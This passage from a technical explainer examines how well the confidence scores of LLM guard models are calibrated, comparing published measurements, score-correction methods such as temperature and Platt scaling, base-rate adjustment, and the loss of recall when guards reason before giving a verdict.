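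A classifier can have a low ECE without ranking messages well. If 30% of messages are harmful and a classifier gives every message a score of 0.3, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate harmful messages from harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a milder case from a comparison of general chat models used as moderators. The test had about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

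The overall ECE can also hide large differences between harmful and harmless messages. In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 36.8%, but its ECE was 3.0% on harmful messages and 73.0% on harmless ones. The error on harmless messages was high because the model flagged 85% of them, usually with high confidence.

### Why margins grow too large

Developers usually train guard models with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If only the two answer tokens matter, the loss for a message labelled harmful is

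loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

At a margin of 2, the verdict is already right and the loss is 0.127. The loss falls to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and to 0.000045 at a margin of 10, but it never reaches zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, so it keeps widening the margin on examples the model already classifies correctly.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) attributes poor calibration of token probabilities to training losses that don't target calibration. This explanation is incomplete, because cross-entropy does reward calibration on examples the model can't distinguish. For example, if the model can't distinguish ten training messages and nine are labeled "harmful", the total loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.

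But a model with billions of weights can learn to recognise individual training messages, including the tenth one. Once it gets all ten right, every further increase in the margins lowers the loss. New messages from the same source will still be harmful only nine times in ten, but the model now gives them margins far above 2.2. The labels add to the problem because, when two of three reviewers call a message harmful, the training data usually records it as harmful and omits the disagreement.

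Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect on general chat models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths and found that the most likely first token was about 50,000 times as probable as the twentieth most likely, although answers that began with either were almost equally accurate. Those tokens were opening words such as "First", so the result may not apply to verdicts.

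### Nine guard models in 2024

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the models could check users' messages, and all nine could check a chatbot's replies. The researchers calculated the two-token probability for each item and computed the ECE with 15 bins.

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on users' messages, at 14.4%, and the guard model MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Results varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots.

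Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident, including WildGuard and all three versions of Llama Guard. MD-Judge and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard did not. The three Llama Guard versions usually misclassified a larger share of harmful messages than of harmless ones. On NVIDIA's Aegis test set, Llama Guard 3 missed 43.3% of harmful messages and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. Its many wrong "safe" verdicts suggest that its margins were too low overall as well as too far from zero.

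Calibration was much worse when the models judged jailbreak prompts than when they judged the replies. The ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard on the prompts, compared with 12.1% to 30.8% on the replies. The researchers suspected that jailbreak prompts differ more from the training data than the replies do. They also checked whether prompt length explained the high ECE, but the ECE was similar or lower for the longest prompts.

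Liu and colleagues treat WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% as a warning because the model also had an F1 of 92.8% on the same prompts. But with an F1 that high, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so the errors could add no more than 13.4 points to the ECE, even if every wrong verdict had a confidence of 100%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21.5 points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. WildGuard was probably underconfident on these prompts, which is less dangerous than the ECE alone suggests.

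The calibration of verdicts on replies also depended on which chatbot wrote them. Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. There were only 33 to 69 replies per chatbot, so small differences may be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points. All nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0% on replies from GPT-4, which refused the attacks clearly and so made its replies easy to classify.

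In two further tests, the researchers gave the models almost nothing to judge, replacing the user's message first with a single space and then with the word "unsafe".

| Guard model | Probability of "safe", space | Probability of "safe", the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
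| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

A space has no content, so these probabilities show which verdict each model is biased towards. A single harmless word then reversed Llama Guard's verdict.

For the second test, the researchers kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's reply with a space. A blank reply can't break a safety policy, so the verdict should be "safe" whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless messages and 16.4% after harmful ones, so its score depended partly on the user's message when it should have depended only on the reply.

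### Measurements from 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* measured 13 newer and older guard models on seven datasets in September 2026. It introduces one of them, LLaDA-Guard, which scores a message by how well each label explains the text. The table shows seven of the thirteen. Log loss is the training loss above, averaged over test messages.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset | Average log loss |
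|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 2.5% to 21.1% | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% to 65.4% | 0.63 |

A classifier that always answers 0.5 has a log loss of log 2, or 0.69. Llama Guard 4's log loss was higher, even though its ECE is close to the middle of the group. A wrong verdict with a margin of 20 adds a loss of about 20, so a small number of such confident errors would explain the result.

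For a filter, errors like these matter more than an average gap. *Safety Reconstructed* also counts overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the best models at ranking messages but made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would miss these overconfident errors.

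General chat models tend to be worse calibrated than dedicated guard models. Hu found an average ECE of 20.5% for six chat models and 13% for four guard models, after excluding datasets that overlapped with a guard model's training data. On the full test, all six chat models had a log loss above 0.69, so answering 0.5 every time would have given a lower loss. For all six, the confidence figures in the model's written answers had a lower ECE than its token scores, but the token scores were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

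Unfamiliar formats cause larger calibration errors. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested six public guard models on logs of AI agents and on operator-supplied policies. Every model had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE of 39.5% to 49.2% on these benchmarks, compared with 2.1% to 9.3% on ordinary messages and replies.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues report 4.5% for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 28.8%. The F1 scores also differ, at 78.8% and 66.1%, so the two teams probably obtained different verdicts from the model. *Safety Reconstructed* used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which may explain part of the difference. Operators therefore have to measure calibration on the exact setup they will deploy.

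### Corrections as changes to the margin

An operator can correct scores without retraining the model. Most methods multiply the margin by a constant, add a constant to it, or do both.

Temperature scaling divides the margin by a number T, as in the ShieldGemma formula. The operator tries different values of T on labelled messages that the model didn't see in training, and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. A T above 1 reduces overconfidence. For example, T = 9 cuts a margin of 6.9 to 0.77, which lowers the score from 0.999 to 0.68. Dividing by a positive T doesn't change the margin's sign, so temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

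Platt scaling replaces the margin m with am + b. The operator fits a and b by logistic regression, using the margin to predict the labels. The slope a scales the margin, as 1/T does, and b corrects a bias towards one verdict.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled messages. The software runs the model on an empty input, such as a space, and records the margin m₀. It then divides each answer's probability by that answer's probability on the empty input, which is equivalent to replacing the margin m with m − m₀. If the model leans towards "safe" on the empty input, the correction shifts every message's margin towards "unsafe" by the same amount.

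Batch calibration estimates the model's lean toward one answer from real messages, and it also needs no labels. The software averages the two-token probability over a batch to get p̄, then uses m − log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) as the corrected score.

The table applies each method to three invented messages with margins of −2, −0.5 and 4. It shows the resulting probabilities of harm.

| Method | New margin | First message | Second message | Third message |
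|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | m/2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Platt, a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.5m + 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Contextual, m₀ = −1.1 | m + 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Batch, p̄ = 0.2 | m + 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The last three methods raise the second message's score above 0.5, so its verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". The messages rank in the same order in every row, so none of these methods can improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

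Isotonic regression finds the probabilities that fit the labels best while never decreasing as the margin rises, without assuming a formula. Suppose six messages, sorted from the lowest margin to the highest, have the labels harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful, harmful. The second message is harmful but has a lower margin than the third and fourth, which are harmless, so the method merges the three and gives each a probability of 1/3, the fraction of them that are harmful. The six probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

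*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes that isotonic regression can correct errors that don't fit Platt's S-shaped curve, but that its results vary more from sample to sample. The example shows why, since two harmful messages were enough to produce a probability of 1, which a larger sample would almost certainly lower. Merging also creates ties, so an operator with a strict limit on false alarms should keep thresholding the original margin.

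### How well the corrections work

A single temperature works well when the new messages resemble the ones used to choose it. Hu chose a temperature for each chat model using half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a drop in ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard model that writes only a label.

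Calibration can make a bad moderator's scores reflect how often it is wrong without making its verdicts more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts were right only 54% of the time in Hu's test, so a calibrated version has to give most messages a score near 0.5. It still flags 85% of harmless messages at a threshold of 0.5.

The gains are much smaller on data that wasn't used to choose the temperature. Liu and colleagues chose temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied them to the other datasets as well. The table shows the average ECE on users' messages, in percent. The first four columns of results cover all seven datasets, and the last column leaves out the two that contain only harmful messages.

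| Guard model | None | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Five mixed datasets, none → contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 19.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 20.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 19.7 → 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 15.5 → 15.7 |
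| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.1 → 33.7 |

Temperature scaling worked better when the labelled messages came from the same source as the test prompts. Fitting the temperature on 100 messages from WildGuard's training data cut Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature from XSTest had cut it only to 26.0%. An ECE of 19.9% is still large, probably because a temperature can't correct the model's lean towards "safe". For MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with, temperature scaling raised the average ECE on replies from 11.4% to 14.5%.

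Contextual calibration addresses the lean by subtracting m₀, the margin for a blank message, from each message's margin. Llama Guard gave a blank message a 75.5% probability of "safe" and 24.5% of "unsafe", so m₀ is log(0.245/0.755), or −1.13. A message with a score of 0.30 has a margin of −0.85. Subtracting m₀ raises the margin to 0.28 and the score to 0.57. With this correction, Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 28.5% to 25.8%.

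For WildGuard, the same method made calibration much worse. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5% on a blank message, so m₀ is −5.3 and the correction adds 5.3 to every margin. A message with a score of 0.02 rises to 0.80, and everything that scored above 0.005 is classified as "unsafe". This helps explain why WildGuard's average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the messages are harmless, ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. On the two datasets with only harmful messages, it fell to 0.2% or less, because every message there should be flagged.

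Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for users' messages, since it lowered the average ECE for five of the six models. But two of the datasets contain no harmless messages, so any correction that shifts every score toward "unsafe" lowers the ECE on them. On the five mixed datasets, contextual calibration helped only Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive. It also did poorly on replies, where it raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

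A blank message may be a poor way to measure a model's lean. It is harmless, so a good guard model should confidently call it "safe", and the correction treats this correct answer as a bias. A lean can also come from the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in four of twelve tests, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. Averaging the margins from both letter assignments would cancel most of that lean without a blank message.

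Batch calibration moves the average score towards 0.5, which is reasonable only if about half of the batch is harmful. On a dataset of 100 harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%. It would do even worse on live traffic. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly calibrated model has an average score of 0.001, and batch calibration would add 6.9 to every margin.

Platt scaling can correct the scale with a slope and the lean with a constant, but the correction for the lean may not carry over to new data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's estimates of whether its answers to maths questions were correct. Across three datasets, the fitted slopes stayed between 0.53 and 0.57, while the constants ranged from −1.74 to 0.48. An operator who moves a filter to a new source of messages might therefore keep the slope and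 re-estimate only the constant.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling on part of OpenAI's moderation dataset. Isotonic regression usually had the lower ECE on the rest of that dataset, but the ranking of the two methods was less consistent on XSTest.

Small tests can make any of these methods look too good or too bad. *NEXUS* (2026) reports that Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 for a system that scores AI agents' actions. Its calibration plot uses only 128 examples in 15 bins. With 128 examples spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. If the ECE comes from the same examples, 0.013 is plausible only if most scores were close to 0 or 1.

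Developers can also improve calibration during training. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a single message or an agent's log. They penalised their model when its confidence in one version was higher than the probability it gave the correct label in the others. Their model uses an added classification layer instead of answer tokens, but the same corrections apply. On the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, its average ECE was 30.0% without the penalty and 7.9% with it. Temperature scaling reached 18.5%, contextual calibration 15.3%, and a method that learns to predict the temperature 10.3%. The temperature was chosen using the same artificial data as the training examples, so the benchmarks again tested temperature scaling on messages unlike those used to choose the temperature.

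*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found a similar benefit from training guard models to give the same score to different wordings of a message. The models' calibration was at least as good as with temperature scaling, although the training didn't target it.

### Correcting for how rare harm is

If an operator calibrates a guard model on a test set in which half of the messages are harmful, its probabilities will be wrong in live traffic where only one message in 1,000 is harmful. The same score is much more likely to belong to a harmless message in live traffic than in the test set.

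Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π₀ be the share of harmful messages in the test set and π₁ the share in live traffic. The corrected margin is

m + log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − log(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

If π₀ is one half, the last term is zero. If π₁ is one in 1,000, the middle term is log(1/999), or −6.9. A message that scores 98% has a margin of 3.9. The correction lowers the margin to −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

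The result also follows from counting. A calibrated score of 98% on the balanced test set means that such scores are 49 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. Live traffic has 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so the odds that this message is harmful are 49 to 999, a probability of 4.7%. To have a 50% chance of being harmful in live traffic, a message would need a score of 99.9% on the balanced scale. Checking the model's calibration at that score would take thousands of labelled messages, because only about one in 1,000 messages with that score should be harmless.

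*Safety Reconstructed* turns LLaDA-Guard's scores into probabilities by assuming that harmful and harmless messages are equally common, so those probabilities need the same correction before an operator uses them on live traffic.

The formula assumes that the scores are calibrated on the test set and that only the proportion of harmful messages changes. Harmful messages must have the same distribution of scores in live traffic as in the test set, and so must harmless ones. This may not hold when the harmless test messages are deliberately tricky, like those in XSTest. Ordinary requests for recipes or train times would receive high scores less often than these, so a high score would be stronger evidence of harm than the formula suggests. Jailbreaks would cause the opposite error if they gave harmful messages lower scores than in the test set.

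The operator also has to know how common harm is in live traffic. If one in 500 messages is harmful instead of one in 1,000, the probability that the same message is harmful is 8.9% instead of 4.7%. If the operator has since calibrated the scores on a different set, the share in the training data is the wrong value for π₀.

ECE is a poor check on the result. Suppose 0.1% of live messages have a score of 98% but only 5% of them are harmful, and every other score is perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.001 × 0.93, or less than 0.1%, even though nearly every flag is wrong. The operator should measure calibration separately for high-scoring messages. If reviewers label 200 messages whose corrected probability is 4.7%, about nine should be harmful, give or take three by chance.

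With the corrected margin, an operator can set the threshold according to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 0.048, which corresponds to a score of 98% on the balanced scale.

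## What happens to the score when the classifier reasons first?

A reasoning guard, such as a GuardReasoner model, generates an explanation of whether a request is harmful before it generates the label. The software can still compare the two answer-token logits after the reasoning, but the reasoning usually already contains a conclusion, so the difference between them mostly reflects how well each label fits that conclusion.

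### One message, many chains

Suppose a user asks how to get past a shop's alarm at night. In one run, the model writes that the user wants to burgle a closed shop, and "unsafe" then gets a probability of 0.999. In another run, it writes that the user may be a shopkeeper who forgot the code, and "unsafe" gets 0.001. Neither score shows that the message is ambiguous.

If x is the message and c the chain, the answer token gives P(unsafe | x, c). The score of the message itself is the average over every chain the model could write, weighted by how likely each chain is:

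P(unsafe | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(unsafe | x, c)

If 70% of the chains conclude that the request is harmful, the average score is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70, but a single run returns either 0.999 or 0.001.

An operator can't add up every possible chain but can sample a few and average their scores. With five chains, the average can be only 0.001, 0.201, 0.400, 0.600, 0.799 or 0.999, depending on how many chains conclude that the request is harmful. Real probabilities vary a little from chain to chain, so the averages form narrow clusters around these values. Averaging five scores therefore gives hardly more detail than counting five text verdicts. All five chains would call the shop question harmful 17% of the time, and it would then score about as high as the most blatant requests.

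*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the same obstacle with language models that judge evidence. When the judge had to write its reasoning first, the verdict token only copied a decision already made in the reasoning, so its probability couldn't show whether another verdict had been a serious candidate. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the narrower spread of grades after an explanation to the model's commitment to one line of reasoning. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models were more confident when they reasoned before answering, and that their confidence rose more when the answer was wrong.

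### Recall with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues measured how reasoning first affects a filter with a strict limit on false alarms, using two tasks. In the safety task, the model judged whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply was safe. In the hallucination task, it judged whether an answer was faithful to a source text supplied with the question.

The researchers ran each model with and without reasoning, forcing the answer position both times. Without reasoning, they added the start of a JSON answer, `{"classification": "`, to the prompt and read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe" for the next token. With reasoning, they let the model finish reasoning, then added the same key and read the same logits. Some models reason by default, so the researchers switched this off by supplying an empty reasoning block. The two answer tokens usually had nearly all the probability, so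 low probability on those tokens can't explain the results.

The table shows averages over the test sets, in percent. The first row shows a Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data, and Lynx-8B was trained to detect hallucinations. The other models had no training for the task.

| Model and task | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, without → with reasoning |
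|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 |
| K2-Think, safety | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), safety | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 |

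In the safety task, reasoning lowered average recall at 1% FPR for all nine models, by 2 to 26 percentage points. The gap narrows at higher FPRs. The fine-tuned Llama, for example, lost 26 points at 1% FPR and 17 at 5%. In the hallucination task, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall slightly at 3% FPR, from 61.6% to 62.0%, and more at 5% FPR, from 65.6% to 69.1%.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on written reasoning chains made the problem worse. It raised recall at 1% FPR by 8.2 points without reasoning but lowered it by 15.7 points with reasoning.

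Some test sets showed very large losses. On XSTest, the fine-tuned model caught 78.2% of harmful replies at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) without reasoning, but none with reasoning. With reasoning, it caught 97.4% at a threshold of 0.5 but only 2.6% at 5% FPR, so about 5% of the harmless replies scored at least as high as nearly all of the harmful ones.

Part of the gain in accuracy from reasoning comes from the choice of threshold. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, at a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 66.6% without reasoning and 81.4% with it. But its area under the ROC curve was higher without reasoning, at 0.950 compared with 0.921. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught 74.9% of harmful messages without reasoning. About 69% of the dataset is harmless, so its accuracy at that threshold would be 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.749, or 89%. The same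 calculation with reasoning gives 83%. An operator who can adjust the threshold may therefore not need the reasoning to improve accuracy.

### How the score changes along the chain

To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the model after each token of its reasoning, added the classification key and read the probability of "unsafe". In one example, Llama-3-8B classified a harmless message from ToxicChat. The probability went from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% by the end, so the reasoning changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

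They then averaged such traces over all the false alarms in each of several models, and every average rose steadily towards certainty. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false alarm is a harmless message whose score ended above 0.5, so the averages leave out messages whose scores fell during the reasoning. The scores also ended near 1 rather than at 0.6 or 0.7, which is stronger evidence.

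Reasoning also corrected many errors. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. This would greatly improve a filter with a threshold of 0.5, but it might not help one with a strict FPR limit. That filter has to rank the remaining false alarms below the harmful messages, and it can't if both score close to 1.

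### Reasoning guards in 2026

Two studies by the same researcher have since looked for this pattern in published reasoning guards. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a text-only GuardReasoner model with LeanGuard, a small classifier trained on the same 127,465 examples without their reasoning chains. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while GuardReasoner caught 10.1%.

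*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* repeated the comparison in July 2026 with models that also accept images. After reasoning, 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL-3B's scores were at zero or one, and the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% FPR. The other model, ResponseGuard, produced well-calibrated scores that varied enough to identify uncertain cases. Excluding the half of the items it was least confident about lowered its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

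The LeanGuard and ResponseGuard comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because both guards use trained classification heads instead of answer tokens and each is built on a different model from the guard it is compared with. Chegini and colleagues kept the model the same, so their experiment is better evidence that the reasoning chain causes the loss. In all three studies, the trained reasoning guards learned from GuardReasoner's data or its multimodal successor, so a guard trained on other chains might behave differently.

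In a controlled test of accuracy, Na trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, one to write a reasoning chain and a verdict and the other to write only the verdict. Their F1 scores were 81.35% and 81.42%, respectively. This suggests that a model trained to answer directly loses no accuracy by skipping the chain. Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned model, by contrast, had learned from chains, which may be why it did worse without them.

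Rounding could account for some of the lost recall. Na argues that the gap can't come from the scale of the scores, because rescaling doesn't change their order. That is true of exact scores, but 32-bit probabilities round to 1, and so tie, when the margin between the two answers' logits is above about 17. Such margins occur in practice. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of long-running AI agents that uses language models to verify claims, checked 153 verdicts and found that the losing answer had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a margin of 23.

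That study therefore recorded the margin as well, but this may not be enough, because two of its three models still gave scores too close to binary for a tuned threshold. Chegini and colleagues also plotted QwQ-32B's scores on the margin scale and found that reasoning gave extreme margins to more of the harmless messages, so rounding is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

### When reasoning helps

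On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 in the hallucination task, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at a threshold of 0.5, so few confident false alarms could outrank real hallucinations. In the safety task, its false positive rate at that threshold was 17.3%. A reasoning guard can therefore meet a strict false positive limit if its verdicts already come close to meeting it.

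Reasoning is also more useful when the verdict takes several steps to work out. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%. Recall at 1% FPR rose only from 10.2% to 15.8%, but at 15% FPR it rose from 29.6% to 92.0%. Na expects similar benefits for moderation policies with rules that combine or that require looking something up, though most moderation benchmarks test simpler judgements.

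GuardReasoner-VL-3B also did better than ResponseGuard at judging users' requests, with an average F1 of 78.7% compared with 75.9%. Most of that lead came from images. ResponseGuard did slightly better on chatbots' replies, at 77.3% compared with 76.6%.

A chain also gives reviewers a rationale to inspect, but that rationale may not be the cause of the verdict. When Na had a text-only reasoning guard write new chains for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only 5.1% of them. For GuardReasoner-VL-3B, two chains for the same text led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time. Na concludes that the verdict is mostly determined before the model writes the chain. In support, Na trained a probe on the model's internal state at the verdict and applied it to earlier states. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the end.

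The flat average and the trace that rose from 9% to 99% can both be right. The trace that Chegini and colleagues showed is a single error, and their averages are also over errors, whereas most verdicts are correct and may not change during reasoning. Even when the verdict is stable, the score may not have been extreme from the start. A model could give "unsafe" a probability slightly above 50% before reasoning and close to 100% at the end of every chain.

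### Averaging over chains

The best test of averaging comes from document search, where models such as monoT5 score passages by the logits of "true" and "false". Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to answer directly and another to reason first. The direct model gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning model gave almost none a score in that range.

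One query was about how to treat a jammed finger, and the passage compared jammed and broken fingers. The reasoning model described the passage as "somewhat relevant", then concluded that it had to count as relevant and scored it 0.999. The direct model scored it 0.374.

Jedidi and colleagues then averaged the reasoning model's scores over eight chains, which put 20% of passages back between 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows the effect on NDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, where 100 is perfect. To switch off reasoning, the researchers supplied a chain containing only a statement that the thinking was finished.

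| Qwen2.5-7B version | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason, one chain | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, average of eight chains | 59.2 | 30.7 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

Averaging eight chains helped about as much as skipping the reasoning, but took many times the compute. It may help a reasoning guard even less. If two chains give different answers on only 2.5% of messages, and those differences all come from messages whose chains split evenly, then only 5% of messages have split chains. If the splits are more lopsided, more messages have them, but their averages are closer to 0 or 1. Averaging also can't lower the score of a harmless message that every chain classifies as harmful.

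### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues tried an average that takes less compute, weighting the scores with and without reasoning equally. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR to 79.2%, higher than with either score alone.

If the score with reasoning is always close to 0 or 1, averaging it with the score without reasoning ranks every message that the model calls unsafe after reasoning above every message that it calls safe. For example, a message that scores 1 with reasoning and 0.30 without it averages 0.65, while one that scores 0 with reasoning and 0.95 without it averages 0.475. The score without reasoning sets the order within each group. Averaging works well when the model raises few false alarms after reasoning, as on CovidQA.

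The gains on the safety task were small. For three of the five general models without built-in reasoning, the average had higher recall at 1% FPR than the mode without reasoning, by at most 1.3 points. For the other two, it was lower, by 1.7 points for Llama-3-1B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-32B. An operator would have to generate a full reasoning chain for every message and might get a worse filter than a single forward pass provides.

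### Asking for more certainty

The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least some percentage sure, with thresholds from 60% to 99%. With reasoning, the 90% threshold raised recall on ToxicChat at 1% FPR from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction had less effect without reasoning, perhaps because a model that reasons can take uncertainty into account before choosing a label.

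Chegini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers still did better overall without reasoning. K2-Think on ToxicChat may be an exception, since its recall without reasoning was 49.4% in the main experiment, which didn't use this instruction. The percentage in the prompt isn't a threshold, so the operator still has to set one.

### Putting the verdict first

An operator who wants both a graded score and a rationale can have the model write the verdict first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this order in document search in *Beyond Polarization*, training Qwen3-8B to write its label, then a rationale, then the same label again. On one test set, scores from the first label's logits gave an NDCG@10 of 72.7, compared with 68.2 from the second label's logits. The first label was also ahead on two other test sets, by 3.2 and 2.5 points. The two written labels were identical, so a parser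 would have found no difference between them.

Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the scores that models give after reasoning. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning models as accurate as the direct models in eight of nine tests, but the reasoning models still ranked passages less well in all nine. The researchers suggest that written text can't carry the fine differences in relevance that the model's internal state contains. This can't be the full explanation, because the model can still attend to the original passage when it writes the final label. The researchers present their explanation as a heuristic and leave open whether a different design could avoid the loss.

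When the verdict comes first, as in ShieldGemma's prompt, the software can skip the rationale for messages that aren't flagged. But a rationale written after the verdict can't correct it, so the filter loses the gains that reasoning brought on CovidQA and FinanceBench.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* suggests keeping those gains by running a direct classifier on every message and a reasoning guard only on ambiguous ones. In its tests, GuardReasoner-VL-3B generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.1 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for ResponseGuard. If 5% of messages went to the reasoning guard, the average time per message would be about 0.6 seconds.

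## Would another way of reading the model work better?

A guard model reduces the message to a few thousand numbers, called its last hidden state, before it produces any logits. The logit margin is one way to turn these numbers into a score. A developer can also train a small classifier on them, or on numbers from earlier layers. LLaDA-Guard instead scores the text itself under each label.

### The margin as a linear reading

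In a standard output layer, each vocabulary item i has a list of weights w_i. Its logit is the dot product of those weights and the last hidden state h, plus a constant b_i (the bias) in some models. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

m = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h + (b_unsafe − b_safe)

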